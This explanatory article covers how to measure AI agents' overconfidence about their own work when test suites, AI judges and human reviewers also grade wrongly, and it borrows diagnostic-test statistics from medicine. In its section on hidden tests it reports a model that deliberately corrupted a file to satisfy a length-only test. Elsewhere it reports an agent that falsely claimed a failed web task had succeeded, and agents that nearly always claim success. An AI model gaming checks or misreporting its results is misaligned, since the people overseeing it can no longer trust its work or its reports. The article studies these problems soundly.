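# Measuring how accurately AI agents assess themselves when the grader also makes mistakes

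## What is compared when an agent's claims are checked against grades?

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out a task over many steps, such as editing code, querying databases or operating other software, until it treats the work as finished. Most agents then report on the outcome, either by stating that the task is done or by giving a probability that it is. Researchers who study agents' self-assessment measure how well these reports match what the agents actually achieved. To do this, they need a grader to judge every task, which may be a suite of automated tests, a second AI model or a person. Graders also make mistakes. Medical researchers have worked for decades on the same kind of problem, which is how to evaluate a diagnostic test when they can only check it against another fallible test.

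Suppose a coding agent reports that it has fixed a bug and is 90% sure the fix is correct. The evaluator runs a hidden test suite, and the patch fails. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case. A reviewing agent, built on the same model as the agent that wrote the patch, estimated a 92% chance that the patch was correct, but the patch failed. In both cases, the agent appears overconfident.

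But the test suite may be at fault. The tasks came from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks taken from the history of real software projects. OpenAI's audit of the benchmark, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, found that some test suites reject working code because they enforce details the task description never mentions, while others pass incomplete fixes because they check too little of the requested feature. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example in which the description called for a single space and the hidden test expected two. An agent that followed that description and reported 90% confidence would have had good reason to, but its failing grade would count as a sign of overconfidence. We can't tell from the failed tests alone whether this happened with the 92% patch.

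### Claim, grade and true success

True success, Y, is 1 if the agent did the task and 0 if it did not. The agent's claim is usually a stated probability of success, Z, but some agents give only a yes or a no. The grade, G, is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

The evaluator wants to compare Z with Y but has only G. Most evaluators compare Z with G instead and report the result as if they had used Y. Kaddour and colleagues, for instance, use "true success probability" for the share of patches that passed the tests. Hanada and Futami (2026) observe in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* that calibration studies in general usually treat their evaluation labels as ground truth. Treating grades as ground truth does little harm when the grader is very good.

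Ten invented tasks are enough to define all the usual measures. In a real evaluation nobody sees the column for Y.

| Task | Stated probability (Z) | Claims "done"? | True success (Y) | Grade (G) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.9 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.9 | yes | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.9 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.9 | yes | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.7 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.7 | yes | 0 | 0 |
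| 8 | 0.7 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.2 | no | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.2 | no | 0 | 0 |

### Measures of self-assessment

The self-assessment gap is the average stated probability minus the true success rate, so a positive gap means overconfidence. Here the agent states 0.70 on average and succeeds on half of the tasks, which gives a gap of +0.20.

Calibration is stricter because it compares stated probabilities with success rates separately at each level of stated probability. The agent succeeded on 60% of the five tasks at 0.9, 33% of the three at 0.7, and 50% of the two at 0.2. Plotting these success rates against the stated probabilities gives the calibration curve. For a perfectly calibrated agent, the curve lies on the diagonal, so E[Y | Z] = Z. For example, such an agent succeeds on nine in ten of the tasks where it states a probability of 0.9.

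Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance from that diagonal, with each level weighted by its share of the tasks. Here it is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.37 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.32. This is larger than the gap of 0.20 because the agent was underconfident on the two tasks at 0.2, which offsets some of its overconfidence in the gap but not in the ECE. Real agents state many different values, so evaluators group neighbouring values into bins, and Hanada and Futami point out that opposite errors within a bin can cancel out. If an evaluator put all ten tasks into a single bin, the ECE would fall to 0.20, the same as the gap.

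An average gap of zero is therefore weak evidence of good calibration. Subtracting 0.2 from every probability the agent stated lowers the average to 0.50 and removes the gap, but the ECE is still 0.20, and the agent now gives two tasks a zero probability of success, although it completed one of them. A more extreme agent might be certain of success on half of its tasks and certain of failure on the rest, but succeed on half of each group. Its gap would be zero and its ECE would be 0.5. In *Calibration*, a paper on medical risk prediction, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) describe four increasingly strict levels of calibration, and agreement of averages is the least strict.

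AUROC depends only on the order of the stated probabilities, not their size. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. The ten tasks give 25 pairs of one success and one failure. With ties counted this way, the success has the higher probability in 14.5 of them, so the AUROC is 0.58, not much better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Subtracting 0.2 from every probability does not change it. Kaddour and colleagues found a similar pattern with real agents. When they told a reviewing agent built on GPT-5.2-Codex to look for bugs, its estimates dropped by about 0.11 on patches that passed the tests and 0.12 on patches that failed. Calibration improved, but the agent became no better at distinguishing passing patches from failing ones.

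Conversely, a forecaster who always states the overall success rate is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which tasks will succeed, as Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) note in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. For the ten tasks, that forecaster says 0.5 every time and has a gap of zero, an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5.

The Brier score, the average squared difference between Z and Y, reflects both properties, and lower is better. The agent scores 0.34. A forecaster who knew only the success rate and always forecast 0.5 would do better, scoring 0.25. Lin and colleagues describe a standard way to split the score into three terms. For this agent, the base rate contributes 0.250, miscalibration adds 0.103, and separating likelier tasks from less likely ones subtracts only 0.013.

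For yes-or-no claims, the natural measure is the false-claim rate, the share of claimed successes that were failures. Four of the agent's eight claimed successes were failures, so its rate is 50%. Published figures often use a different denominator. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measures the share of failures that the agent presented as successes, which on the ten tasks is four out of five, or 80%. Both percentages describe the same behaviour, so a figure is hard to interpret without its denominator. *RUIBench* (2026), a benchmark of the interfaces through which agents control robots, lists the two rates separately.

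An evaluator who has only the grades would compute something else:

| Measure | Against true success (Y) | Against the grade (G) |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate or pass rate | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Self-assessment gap | +0.20 | +0.30 |
| ECE | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| AUROC | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Brier score | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| False-claim rate | 50% | 50% |
| Share of failures claimed as successes | 80% | 67% |

The grader failed good work on tasks 3 and 9 and passed bad work on task 5. Its grades make the agent look more overconfident on average than it was, and much better at telling its successes from its failures. The false-claim rate is still correct, but only because the errors on tasks 3 and 5 cancel. Three errors on other tasks would have changed these measures differently.

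### Describing a fallible grader

Epidemiologists describe how a test performs separately for people who have a condition and people who don't. We can describe the grader the same way by sorting the ten tasks into a two-by-two table.

| | True success (Y = 1) | True failure (Y = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Grader passes (G = 1) | 3 | 1 |
| Grader fails (G = 0) | 2 | 4 |

Sensitivity, s, is the share of true successes that the grader passes, here 3 of 5 or 0.6. Specificity, t, is the share of true failures that the grader fails, here 4 of 5 or 0.8. The Youden index is J = s + t − 1, which here is 0.4. A perfect grader has J = 1. At J = 0, the grader passes failures and successes at the same rate, so its grades carry no information about success. If J is negative, the grader passes failures at a higher rate than successes, and reversing its verdicts would make J positive.

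Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right (7 of 10 here), is a simpler summary, but it depends on how common successes are. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges on 1,000 AI responses, of which 8.3% broke a rule. One judge was right 90% of the time and caught 57% of the violations, while the other was right 85% of the time and caught 76%. The less accurate judge had the higher Youden index (0.61 against 0.49) because most of the other judge's accuracy came from correctly passing the many harmless responses.

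All of these figures assume that someone knows Y. In medicine, Y comes from the gold standard, which Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, describe as a definitive method free of error. Cost, risk to patients or ethical objections often rule out such a method, and Walter and Irwig cite a finding that about a third of medical articles evaluating diagnostic tests used no well-defined gold standard. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a reporting guideline for such studies, therefore uses the term reference standard for the best available method for establishing whether the condition is present. It calls the test being checked against that standard the index test. An imperfect reference standard is the best available method but still makes errors.

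Errors in the reference standard can make a good test look poor. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed data on 261 patients whose doctors had looked for precancerous lesions both by examining cells and by biopsy. When biopsy was treated as the truth, the cell test had a sensitivity of 0.65. But biopsy misses about a quarter of such lesions, and one correction for its known error rates raised the estimate to 0.89. That correction assumes that the two tests err independently among patients with the same true condition. If they don't, the corrected estimate can be wrong too.

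### The claim as a diagnostic test

An agent's claim is a diagnostic test in which the tasks are the patients, true success is the condition, and "done" is a positive result. The grader is a second, imperfect test for the same condition. Checking claims against grades is therefore like checking the cell test against the biopsy, with the claim as the index test and the grader as the reference standard. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) make the grader's half of this analogy explicit in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, where they treat scoring by an AI judge as estimating a disease's prevalence from an imperfect screening test.

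The agent's claim therefore has its own sensitivity and specificity. In the ten-task example, the agent claimed success on four of the five tasks it completed, a sensitivity of 0.8, and on four of the five it failed, a specificity of 0.2. Its Youden index is zero, so a claim of "done" from this agent gives no information about whether the task was done. Checked against the grades, the same claim appears to have a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.33, and seems mildly informative, because two of the grader's three errors, on tasks 5 and 9, happened to agree with the agent's claims.

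Some real agents behave almost like a test that is always positive. The agent in *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) almost always reported success, whether its solution was optimal, mediocre or wrong. Advani found two agent designs that recorded success every time they finished, and left them out of the analysis because such a record doesn't show whether the agent succeeded. Always claiming success gives perfect sensitivity, zero specificity and a Youden index of zero.

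An evaluator can count a stated probability as a "yes" when it is above a chosen cut-off, and each cut-off gives a different test. AUROC summarises the tests across all cut-offs. Medical researchers use the same statistic for blood markers and risk scores.

The analogy also explains why the false-claim rate on one benchmark is a poor guide to the rate on another. The false-claim rate is one minus what epidemiologists call the positive predictive value, the chance that a person with a positive result has the condition. Walter and Irwig stress that this value changes with the condition's prevalence even when the test stays the same. Suppose an agent claims success on 90% of the tasks it completes correctly and 50% of the tasks it fails. On easy tasks, where it succeeds 80% of the time, about 12% of its success claims are false. If it succeeds only 20% of the time, 69% are false, even though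 it claims success on the same shares of correct and failed tasks.

### What the data can determine

Statisticians call a quantity identified if the distribution of the observable data leaves only one possible value for it. The equation x + y = 10 does not identify x, because y is also unknown.

A single grader leaves the evaluator in a worse position. The pass rate depends on the true success rate, written θ, and on both of the grader's error rates:

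pass rate = s × θ + (1 − t) × (1 − θ)

The one observable number, the pass rate, depends on three unknowns (the success rate, s and t), as Walter and Irwig count them for a single medical observer. The pass rate of 40% in the example fits a success rate of 50% with the grader described above (s = 0.6, t = 0.8). It fits equally well a success rate of 40% with a perfect grader, or 20% with a lenient grader that has s = 0.8 and t = 0.7. With an average stated probability of 0.70, the self-assessment gap would be 0.20, 0.30 or 0.50, respectively. Grading a million more tasks would make the estimate of the pass rate very precise, but it would not help determine which of the three gaps is correct.

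A quantity is partially identified when the data confine it to a range but don't determine its exact value. Choi and colleagues give a simple case. Suppose an evaluator establishes the truth for 60 of an agent's 100 outputs and finds 45 successes. The other 40 could all be failures or all be successes, so the success rate for all 100 is between 45% and 85%. This range comes from the 40 unknown results, whereas a confidence interval expresses the uncertainty from random sampling. If the evaluator picked the 60 at random, sampling theory supports a much narrower estimate around 75%, at a stated risk of error, but if the agent picked them, only the range from 45% to 85% is safe.

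## How large are the reported gaps, and how accurate were the graders?

Kaddour and colleagues found in February 2026 that coding agents overstated their chances of success by 34 to 55 percentage points when asked about finished work. They graded the work with SWE-Bench Pro's hidden test suites, and several groups have since examined how often such tests are wrong. Other researchers have measured the errors of AI and human graders. Very few studies measure both an agent's gap and the error rates of the grader used to measure it.

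### Gaps for coding agents

Kaddour and colleagues drew 100 tasks at random from the benchmark and had GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempt each one. The tasks require changes averaging 107 lines across about four files, and an attempt could take 15 minutes. An assessor estimated the chance of success at several stages. Before the work began, it saw the task description and could read the code but not run it. A quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, it saw the attempt so far. At the end, it saw the finished patch applied to the code.

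A separate run of the same model assessed the work, so these estimates measure how well a model judges the work of a copy of itself. An agent that had just done the work might answer differently if it could identify which parts it had guessed at.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches that passed the tests | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Gap before the work | +0.35 | +0.77 | +0.37 |
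| Gap at 25% of the steps | +0.32 | +0.65 | +0.31 |
| Gap at 50% | +0.28 | +0.58 | +0.10 |
| Gap at 75% | +0.12 | +0.45 | −0.10 |
| Gap after the work | +0.39 | +0.55 | +0.34 |
| Gap after the work, when told to find bugs | +0.26 | +0.40 | +0.20 |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after the work, when told to find bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

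After attempting the tasks, GPT gave an average estimate of 73% against a pass rate of 35%, Gemini 77% against 22%, and Claude 61% against 27%. These gaps are too large to be explained by chance in the choice of tasks, since with 100 tasks the 95% margin of error on a pass rate of 35% is about nine points.

Most of the errors were overestimates. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failing patches were 0.7 or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for passing patches were below 0.3. Gemini's estimates before starting work averaged 0.99, so they could barely differ between easier and harder tasks.

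The AUROC figures are much less certain than the gaps. For estimates made after the work, the 95% interval was 0.46 to 0.70 for GPT and 0.42 to 0.67 for Claude, so neither result rules out guessing. All three models scored slightly better before the work than after it, although they had less information then. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch reassures the reviewer. In one case, an assessor gave a task a 45% chance because the solution depended on the exact name of a browser setting, which it could not look up. Once a patch existed, the reviewer thought its logic seemed sound and gave it an 82% chance, but the patch failed. This explanation is tentative because the differences between the two stages are not statistically significant.

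Estimates also fell as the work went on, for both successful and failed attempts. Claude's average estimate dropped from 58% to 17% between the first and last checkpoints, which took its gap from +0.31 to −0.10, the only negative gap in the study. The drop did not reflect better judgement, because Claude's estimates fell slightly more on attempts that went on to pass (by 0.46) than on those that failed (by 0.38).

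When Claude reviewed its finished patches, its average estimate was back up to 61%. This 44-point swing doesn't depend on the tests, because both gaps use the same patches' pass rate, which cancels when we subtract one gap from the other. Errors in the tests could shift every gap in one column of the table by the same amount, but they couldn't create or hide differences between the rows. They could do so for AUROC and ECE, which depend on which patches passed and not only on how many.

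Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the gap for every model. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a plausible one-line addition to a book catalogue's search function an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25%, after noticing that another part of the program would still leave the new field out of its output. The patch failed the tests, and the reason is visible in the code. For Gemini and Claude, the instruction lowered estimates more on failing patches than on passing ones, as it should, though neither difference was statistically significant.

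For GPT, a simpler method worked better than the bug-hunting prompt. Kaddour and colleagues rescaled the ordinary reviewer's estimates with a curve fitted to the grades, a standard technique called Platt scaling. ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the prompt. But the curve adjusts the estimates to match the tests' pass rate, so any grading errors in the tests carry over into the estimates.

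Kaddour and colleagues also checked whether models favour their own work by having GPT and Gemini assess each other's patches on 25 tasks. On average, GPT rated its own patches 0.74 and Gemini's 0.51, while Gemini rated its own 0.72 and GPT's 0.91. Both models were overconfident about both sets of patches, so self-preference can't be the main cause of the overconfidence. It may not explain the difference in GPT's ratings either, because Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher, and GPT's patches passed more often on the full set of 100 tasks.

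The models' predictions were usually wrong even when all three agreed. Before attempting the tasks, they all predicted the same outcome, success or failure, on 87% of them, but only 13% of those shared predictions matched the test results.

### Small gaps and other kinds of task

Some reported gaps are small. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained language models to decide, before attempting a problem, whether to solve it themselves or hand it to a stronger system. One version of Qwen3-4B, a small model, decided that it could solve 82.4% of a set of maths problems and could in fact solve 81.8%, a gap of less than one percentage point. Yet only 79.0% of its individual decisions were right, fewer than the 81.8% it would have got right by claiming it could solve every problem. It follows from these percentages that the model claimed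 to be able to solve about 59% of the problems it couldn't solve. A different training method, which rewarded correct decisions directly, raised the share of right decisions to 87.8%.

The grader in that study compared the model's answers with reference answers. Yang and colleagues sampled five answers to each maths problem and counted the problem as solvable if at least one was correct. They required three correct answers for multiple-choice science questions, where a lucky guess is more likely. The "true" rate of 81.8% therefore depends on the threshold the researchers chose, and a stricter one would have lowered the rate and widened the gap for the same claims.

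Tools can raise or lower an agent's confidence in its wrong answers. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave a small model either web search or the ability to run code, and measured its average confidence in wrong answers with and without the tool. On one set of factual questions, this confidence rose from 0.88 without search to 0.95 in a version trained to search. On a set of maths problems, it fell from 0.97 without code to 0.89 in a version trained to run code. They attribute the difference to search returning noisy text that can seem to support a wrong answer, while code gives a definite result.

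Xuan and colleagues also graded against reference answers. Their measure covers only answers marked wrong, so it is especially sensitive to correct answers that the grader rejects because of their wording. It is also not a self-assessment gap. Even the lowest figure, 0.86 on a second set of factual questions answered without search, is very high for answers that were all marked wrong.

Overconfidence also appears outside agent tasks. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, had 12 models answer questions from 38 benchmark tasks and then rate themselves from 1 to 10. Stated confidence was persistently too high. The models' ratings of how much effort a task had taken were less overoptimistic and usually predicted failure better. Lin and colleagues found that, for agents working over up to 50 steps, stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than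 the step number alone.

### Errors in hidden tests

Kaddour and colleagues describe coding as a field with objective criteria of success, because tests either pass or fail. They give no error rates for the tests. OpenAI found both overly strict and overly weak tests in the same benchmark and counted the broken tasks. An automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Investigating agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of these to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). The engineers were also more than twice as likely to cite weak tests as the main problem (9.4% of the benchmark against 4.1%). Neither review looked closely at the 445 tasks the filter had not flagged, so both counts may be too low.

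The audit for *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reached the same count of 200 using a different method. An AI model compared each task's instructions with its tests and reference solution, and a second check examined why four agents had failed. The resulting benchmark keeps 642 of the 731 tasks, some of which were repaired.

OpenAI had earlier found similar faults in an older benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks had already passed human screening. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* covers 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model could not solve consistently in 64 attempts. OpenAI found material problems in 59.4% of these tasks, and in 35.5% the tests required specific implementation details. These were the tasks most likely to be faulty, so the percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark.

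A broken task can still produce a correct grade. When a test is overly strict, an agent may fail because its code is bad, or pass because it happened to choose the details the test demands. To estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity, we need to know how many individual patches the tests graded incorrectly.

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, came closer to this for wrongly failed patches. They had two AI models judge whether a competent developer could write a correct fix that the tests would reject. On tasks that human audits had classified, the pair flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. The pair also flagged 23% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% in SWE-Bench Pro. In one flagged task, the agent had to stop a date-entry form from crashing when someone entered an enormous year. The test required the form to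 return exactly "0-0-0", which the task description never mentions.

Aggarwal and Hu then had an AI model loosen the flagged tests in SWE-bench Verified and used the new versions to regrade 2,186 patches from the 30 best submissions. These patches had all failed the original tests, and 61% of them now passed. Counting them as successes would raise a submission's score by up to 12 percentage points.

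Some of those 61% may still be bad patches, because a looser test passes more incorrect patches as well as more correct ones. Aggarwal and Hu checked this by forcing the same procedure to loosen tests it would otherwise have left alone, on tasks that neither AI model had flagged. On those tasks, 29% of the failed patches then passed. The higher figure for flagged tasks suggests that many of the 61% were wrongly failed, but it doesn't show that all of them were.

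Tests also pass bad work. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,487 attempts by recent models that had passed the tests of five coding benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. For each attempt, an AI agent compared the code with the task's stated requirements and wrote new tests wherever it suspected a violation. A new test counted only if the benchmark's reference solution passed it, the attempt failed it, and a second AI agent agreed that the task required the tested behaviour. By this standard, 1,545 of the passing attempts (34.4%) violated a requirement. In one, the model deliberately corrupted a compressed file to make it shorter, because the official test checked only the file's length.

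These figures suggest that the specificity of the original tests was at most about 74%. The original tests marked 4,375 of the study's 8,862 attempts as failures. If all of those grades were correct, adding the 1,545 refuted attempts gives 5,920 true failures, of which the original tests caught 4,375. The specificity would be lower if the original tests wrongly failed any attempts or if the new tests missed any bad ones. This estimate assumes that the 1,545 refutations are right and that an attempt counts as a failure if it breaks any stated requirement.

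In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) obtained a smaller figure for SWE-bench Verified alone. They wrote stronger tests for about half of the tasks, partly by generating plausible but wrong patches and looking for tests that would reject them. The stronger tests rejected 19.8% of the previously passing patches from the top 30 agents. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

There is evidence of substantial grading errors in both directions on the same benchmark. Correcting the overly strict tests raises scores by up to 12 points, and correcting the weak ones took nearly 17 points off the leader's score. We can't simply add the two corrections, because Aggarwal and Hu regraded only failures, while Yu and colleagues regraded only passes.

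If the tests wrongly failed some patches in Kaddour and colleagues' study, the reported gaps would be too large, and if they wrongly passed some, the gaps would be too small. The amount of test error needed to explain gaps of 34 to 55 points depends on the rates of both errors. None of these audits regraded the patches in that study.

A stricter definition of success would change the grades again. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by the research organisation METR, compared the automated grader of SWE-bench Verified with the judgement of the software's maintainers. As its title indicates, maintainers would reject many patches that pass. They may reject a patch for reasons unrelated to whether it fixes the bug, so the disagreement is partly a difference in standards and not only an error by the tests.

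### Errors by AI judges

For tasks without a test suite, evaluators often ask a language model to decide whether the agent succeeded. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared such judges with experts on 1,302 runs by web agents, which carry out browser tasks such as shopping or updating a work schedule. Six experts reviewed the screenshots, actions and written reasoning from each run. Twelve AI judges and the benchmarks' usual fixed rules then graded the same runs.

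Lù and colleagues report precision, the share of the runs a grader passed that experts also counted as successes. No AI judge reached 70% overall. The rules reached 83.8%, but they passed only 55.9% of the true successes. One task asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The rule accepted only the park's name, so an agent that correctly named Acadia National Park in a full sentence failed.

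Precision depends on how often agents succeed, so it is less useful here than sensitivity and specificity. We can calculate both for WebArena, one of the five benchmarks, because the published percentages fit only one set of counts. The experts counted 119 of the 310 runs as successes. A judge built on GPT-4o passed 151 runs, including 106 of the successes. The rules passed 81 runs, including 64 of the successes.

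| Grader | Runs passed | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, taken as the truth | 38% | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o judge | 49% | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| The benchmark's rules | 26% | 0.54 | 0.91 |

Despite its lower precision, the AI judge was more informative than the rules on this benchmark, with a Youden index of roughly 0.65 compared with 0.45. The judge was too lenient and the rules were too strict. If agents had stated an average probability of success of 50% on these runs, their gap would be 12 points using the experts' grades, 1 point using the judge's and 24 points using the rules. The choice of grader alone could therefore determine whether a paper reports good calibration or severe overconfidence.

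The rules' errors also varied by agent. On WebArena, the rules ranked an agent built on the model Qwen2.5-VL above one built on GPT-4o, 29.5% to 25.6%. The experts put the GPT-4o agent well ahead, 42.3% to 33.3%.

Some of the judges' mistakes came directly from the agent's own account of its work. In one run, an agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed each time, and then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the agent's statement and passed the run. Other mistakes had different causes, as when a judge gave an agent credit for buying a box of cereal that it had only put in the basket.

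A single pair of error rates can also hide large differences between short and long runs. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2027) quotes an analysis of the AgentRewardBench data that split the runs into three groups by length. On the shortest third, three judges recognised between 84% and 88% of the true successes. On the longest third, which included runs cut off at a step limit, they recognised only 18%, 36% and 48%. Ameur and colleagues did not rerun the analysis, and they point out that it doesn't show that length itself is the cause. Long runs may involve harder tasks or more complicated successes.

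The judges in AgentRewardBench used models from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may well do better. But a better model doesn't help if the system around it doesn't use the problems the model detects. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An AI judge scored each conversation, and a separate pass-or-fail check, the gate, decided whether it was acceptable. In one batch, people reading the full transcripts found nine recurring problems, of which the gate had caught two. In another batch of 100 conversations, the readers confirmed 23 defects, none of which the gate had caught. Zhang and colleagues estimate the share caught across all batches at roughly 18%.

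The judge itself detected far more problems than this, writing a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. Most of these notes described problems with the shopping basket or with confirming an order, but the scoring form had no category for such problems, and the judge filed nearly all of them under "brand voice". The gate did not use the judge's scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. The low catch rate therefore results mostly from how the developers set up the system, and is weak evidence of how well the model could read a transcript.

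The share of defects caught corresponds most closely to the grader's specificity, but we shouldn't use 0.18 in a formula for correcting success rates. It is a share of recurring problems, not conversations, and an order can go through despite a defect. Zhang and colleagues also chose scenarios likely to expose problems that develop over several turns, the kind the gate handled worst. They did not measure how often the gate wrongly fails good conversations.

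### Disagreement between people

These error rates are measured against people's verdicts, which can also be wrong. People make fewer mistakes than most automated graders, but they sometimes disagree with each other. In AgentRewardBench, a second expert reviewed the WebArena runs of one agent and reached the same verdict on success in 89.3% of cases. If both experts were equally accurate and their mistakes were unrelated, each would have been right about 94% of the time. If they tended to make the same mistakes, they could have been less accurate and still agreed just as often. The experts resolved their disagreements through discussion, which may have removed some errors.

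Agreement can also look better than it is when one verdict is much more common than the other. Zhang and colleagues had two people independently review 80 conversations for defects, and the reviewers agreed on 72, or 90%. But most conversations had no defect, so the reviewers would have agreed on about 74% by chance. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, here (0.90 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.61. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The 95% interval is wide, from 0.33 to 0.83, because the sample had so few defects.

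One reviewer found 15 conversations with defects and the other found 9. In seven of the eight cases where they differed, one of them had missed a real defect. Relying on a single reviewer would therefore have made the agent look better than it was. Reviewers can also report defects that aren't real. In another batch, they raised 147 suspected problems, and a second check that looked for reasons to reject them confirmed only 85.

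Graders agree more when the question has a clear answer. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026), two people marked a model's answers, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.88 on trivia questions and 0.75 on questions that were ambiguous by design. Judging whether an agent has completed a long task is often more like marking an ambiguous question than a trivia question, because the instructions rarely cover every detail of the result.

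### How often researchers check their graders

Ilia and Aziz also surveyed how researchers grade answers in studies of uncertainty in text generation, the field that produced most methods for measuring agents' confidence. They found 67 relevant papers from 2020 to 2026 in the ACL Anthology, the main archive for research on language processing. Of these, 61 (91%) used automated graders to decide which answers were correct, and only 14 of those 61 (23%) compared the automated grader with human judgement.

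The most common grader was a language model, used in 26 papers. Another 19 measured how much the wording of the model's answer overlapped with a reference answer, and 14 checked for an exact or near-exact match. Graders based on wording are likely to reject correct answers phrased in an unexpected way, as the WebArena rules did with Acadia National Park. Ilia and Aziz couldn't identify the grader in seven papers.

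A poor grader can change the average gap and, as Ilia and Aziz found, which measure of confidence appears to work best. Zhang and colleagues recommend that anyone who uses an AI judge to report an agent's quality also report how many real problems the judge catches. Of the 61 papers with automated graders, 47 had no comparison with people from which to calculate this figure.

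## What do grader errors do to the gap when they are unrelated to the agent's claims?

Grader errors are claim-independent when, among tasks with the same true outcome, the grader errs equally often whatever the agent claimed. For example, a hidden test that requires two spaces where the task description asked for one will reject a correct patch whether the agent was 95% or 40% sure of it. If all of a grader's errors are claim-independent, it passes the same share s of true successes and fails the same share t of true failures at every stated probability. In this simplest case, we can calculate the effect on each measure exactly.

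### The average gap

A task passes either because the agent succeeds (probability θ) and the grader recognises the success (probability s), or because the agent fails (probability 1 − θ) and the grader misses the failure (probability 1 − t). Adding the two gives the pass-rate formula from the first section:

P(G = 1) = s × θ + (1 − t) × (1 − θ)

The measured gap is the average stated probability minus this pass rate, and the true gap is the average stated probability minus θ. When we subtract one from the other, the stated probabilities cancel, which leaves:

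measured gap = true gap + θ × (1 − s) − (1 − θ) × (1 − t)

The term θ × (1 − s) is the share of all tasks on which the grader failed good work, and (1 − θ) × (1 − t) is the share on which it passed bad work. The first raises the gap and the second lowers it, so a harsh grader makes the agent look more overconfident than it is, and a lenient one makes it look less so. In the ten-task example, the grader wrongly failed two tasks and wrongly passed one, so the gap grew by 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10, from 0.20 to 0.30.

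The same accounting explains the WebArena results of Lù and colleagues. If the agents had stated an average probability of 50% across the 310 runs, their gap would have been 12 points by the experts' grades. The GPT-4o judge wrongly failed 13 runs (4 points) and wrongly passed 45 (15 points), which would have reduced the gap to 1 point. The benchmark's fixed rules wrongly failed 55 runs (18 points) and wrongly passed 17 (5 points), which would have increased it to 24 points.

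The two kinds of error cancel when θ × (1 − s) equals (1 − θ) × (1 − t), and this happens at one success rate:

θ = (1 − t) / (2 − s − t)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) derives this threshold for AI judges. In its example, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 gives the right success rate only for a system that succeeds 75% of the time. It overstates the success of weaker systems and understates that of stronger ones. The bias can be large on hard benchmarks, where most of the work is bad and a lenient grader has more of it to pass by mistake. If an agent succeeds on 20% of tasks, this judge passes 42%. An agent that gave itself a 42% chance on average would appear to have no gap, although it was overconfident by 22 points.

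The formula also shows how harsh a grader would have to be to explain all of a large gap. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, GPT-5.2-Codex gave its finished patches an average 73% chance of success, and 35% of them passed. If the true gap were zero, 73% of the patches would be correct, and the tests would have failed more than half of those even if they passed no incorrect ones (sensitivity s = 0.35 / 0.73 = 0.48). The same calculation gives a sensitivity of 0.44 for Claude and 0.29 for Gemini. All three sensitivities would be lower if the tests passed any incorrect patches.

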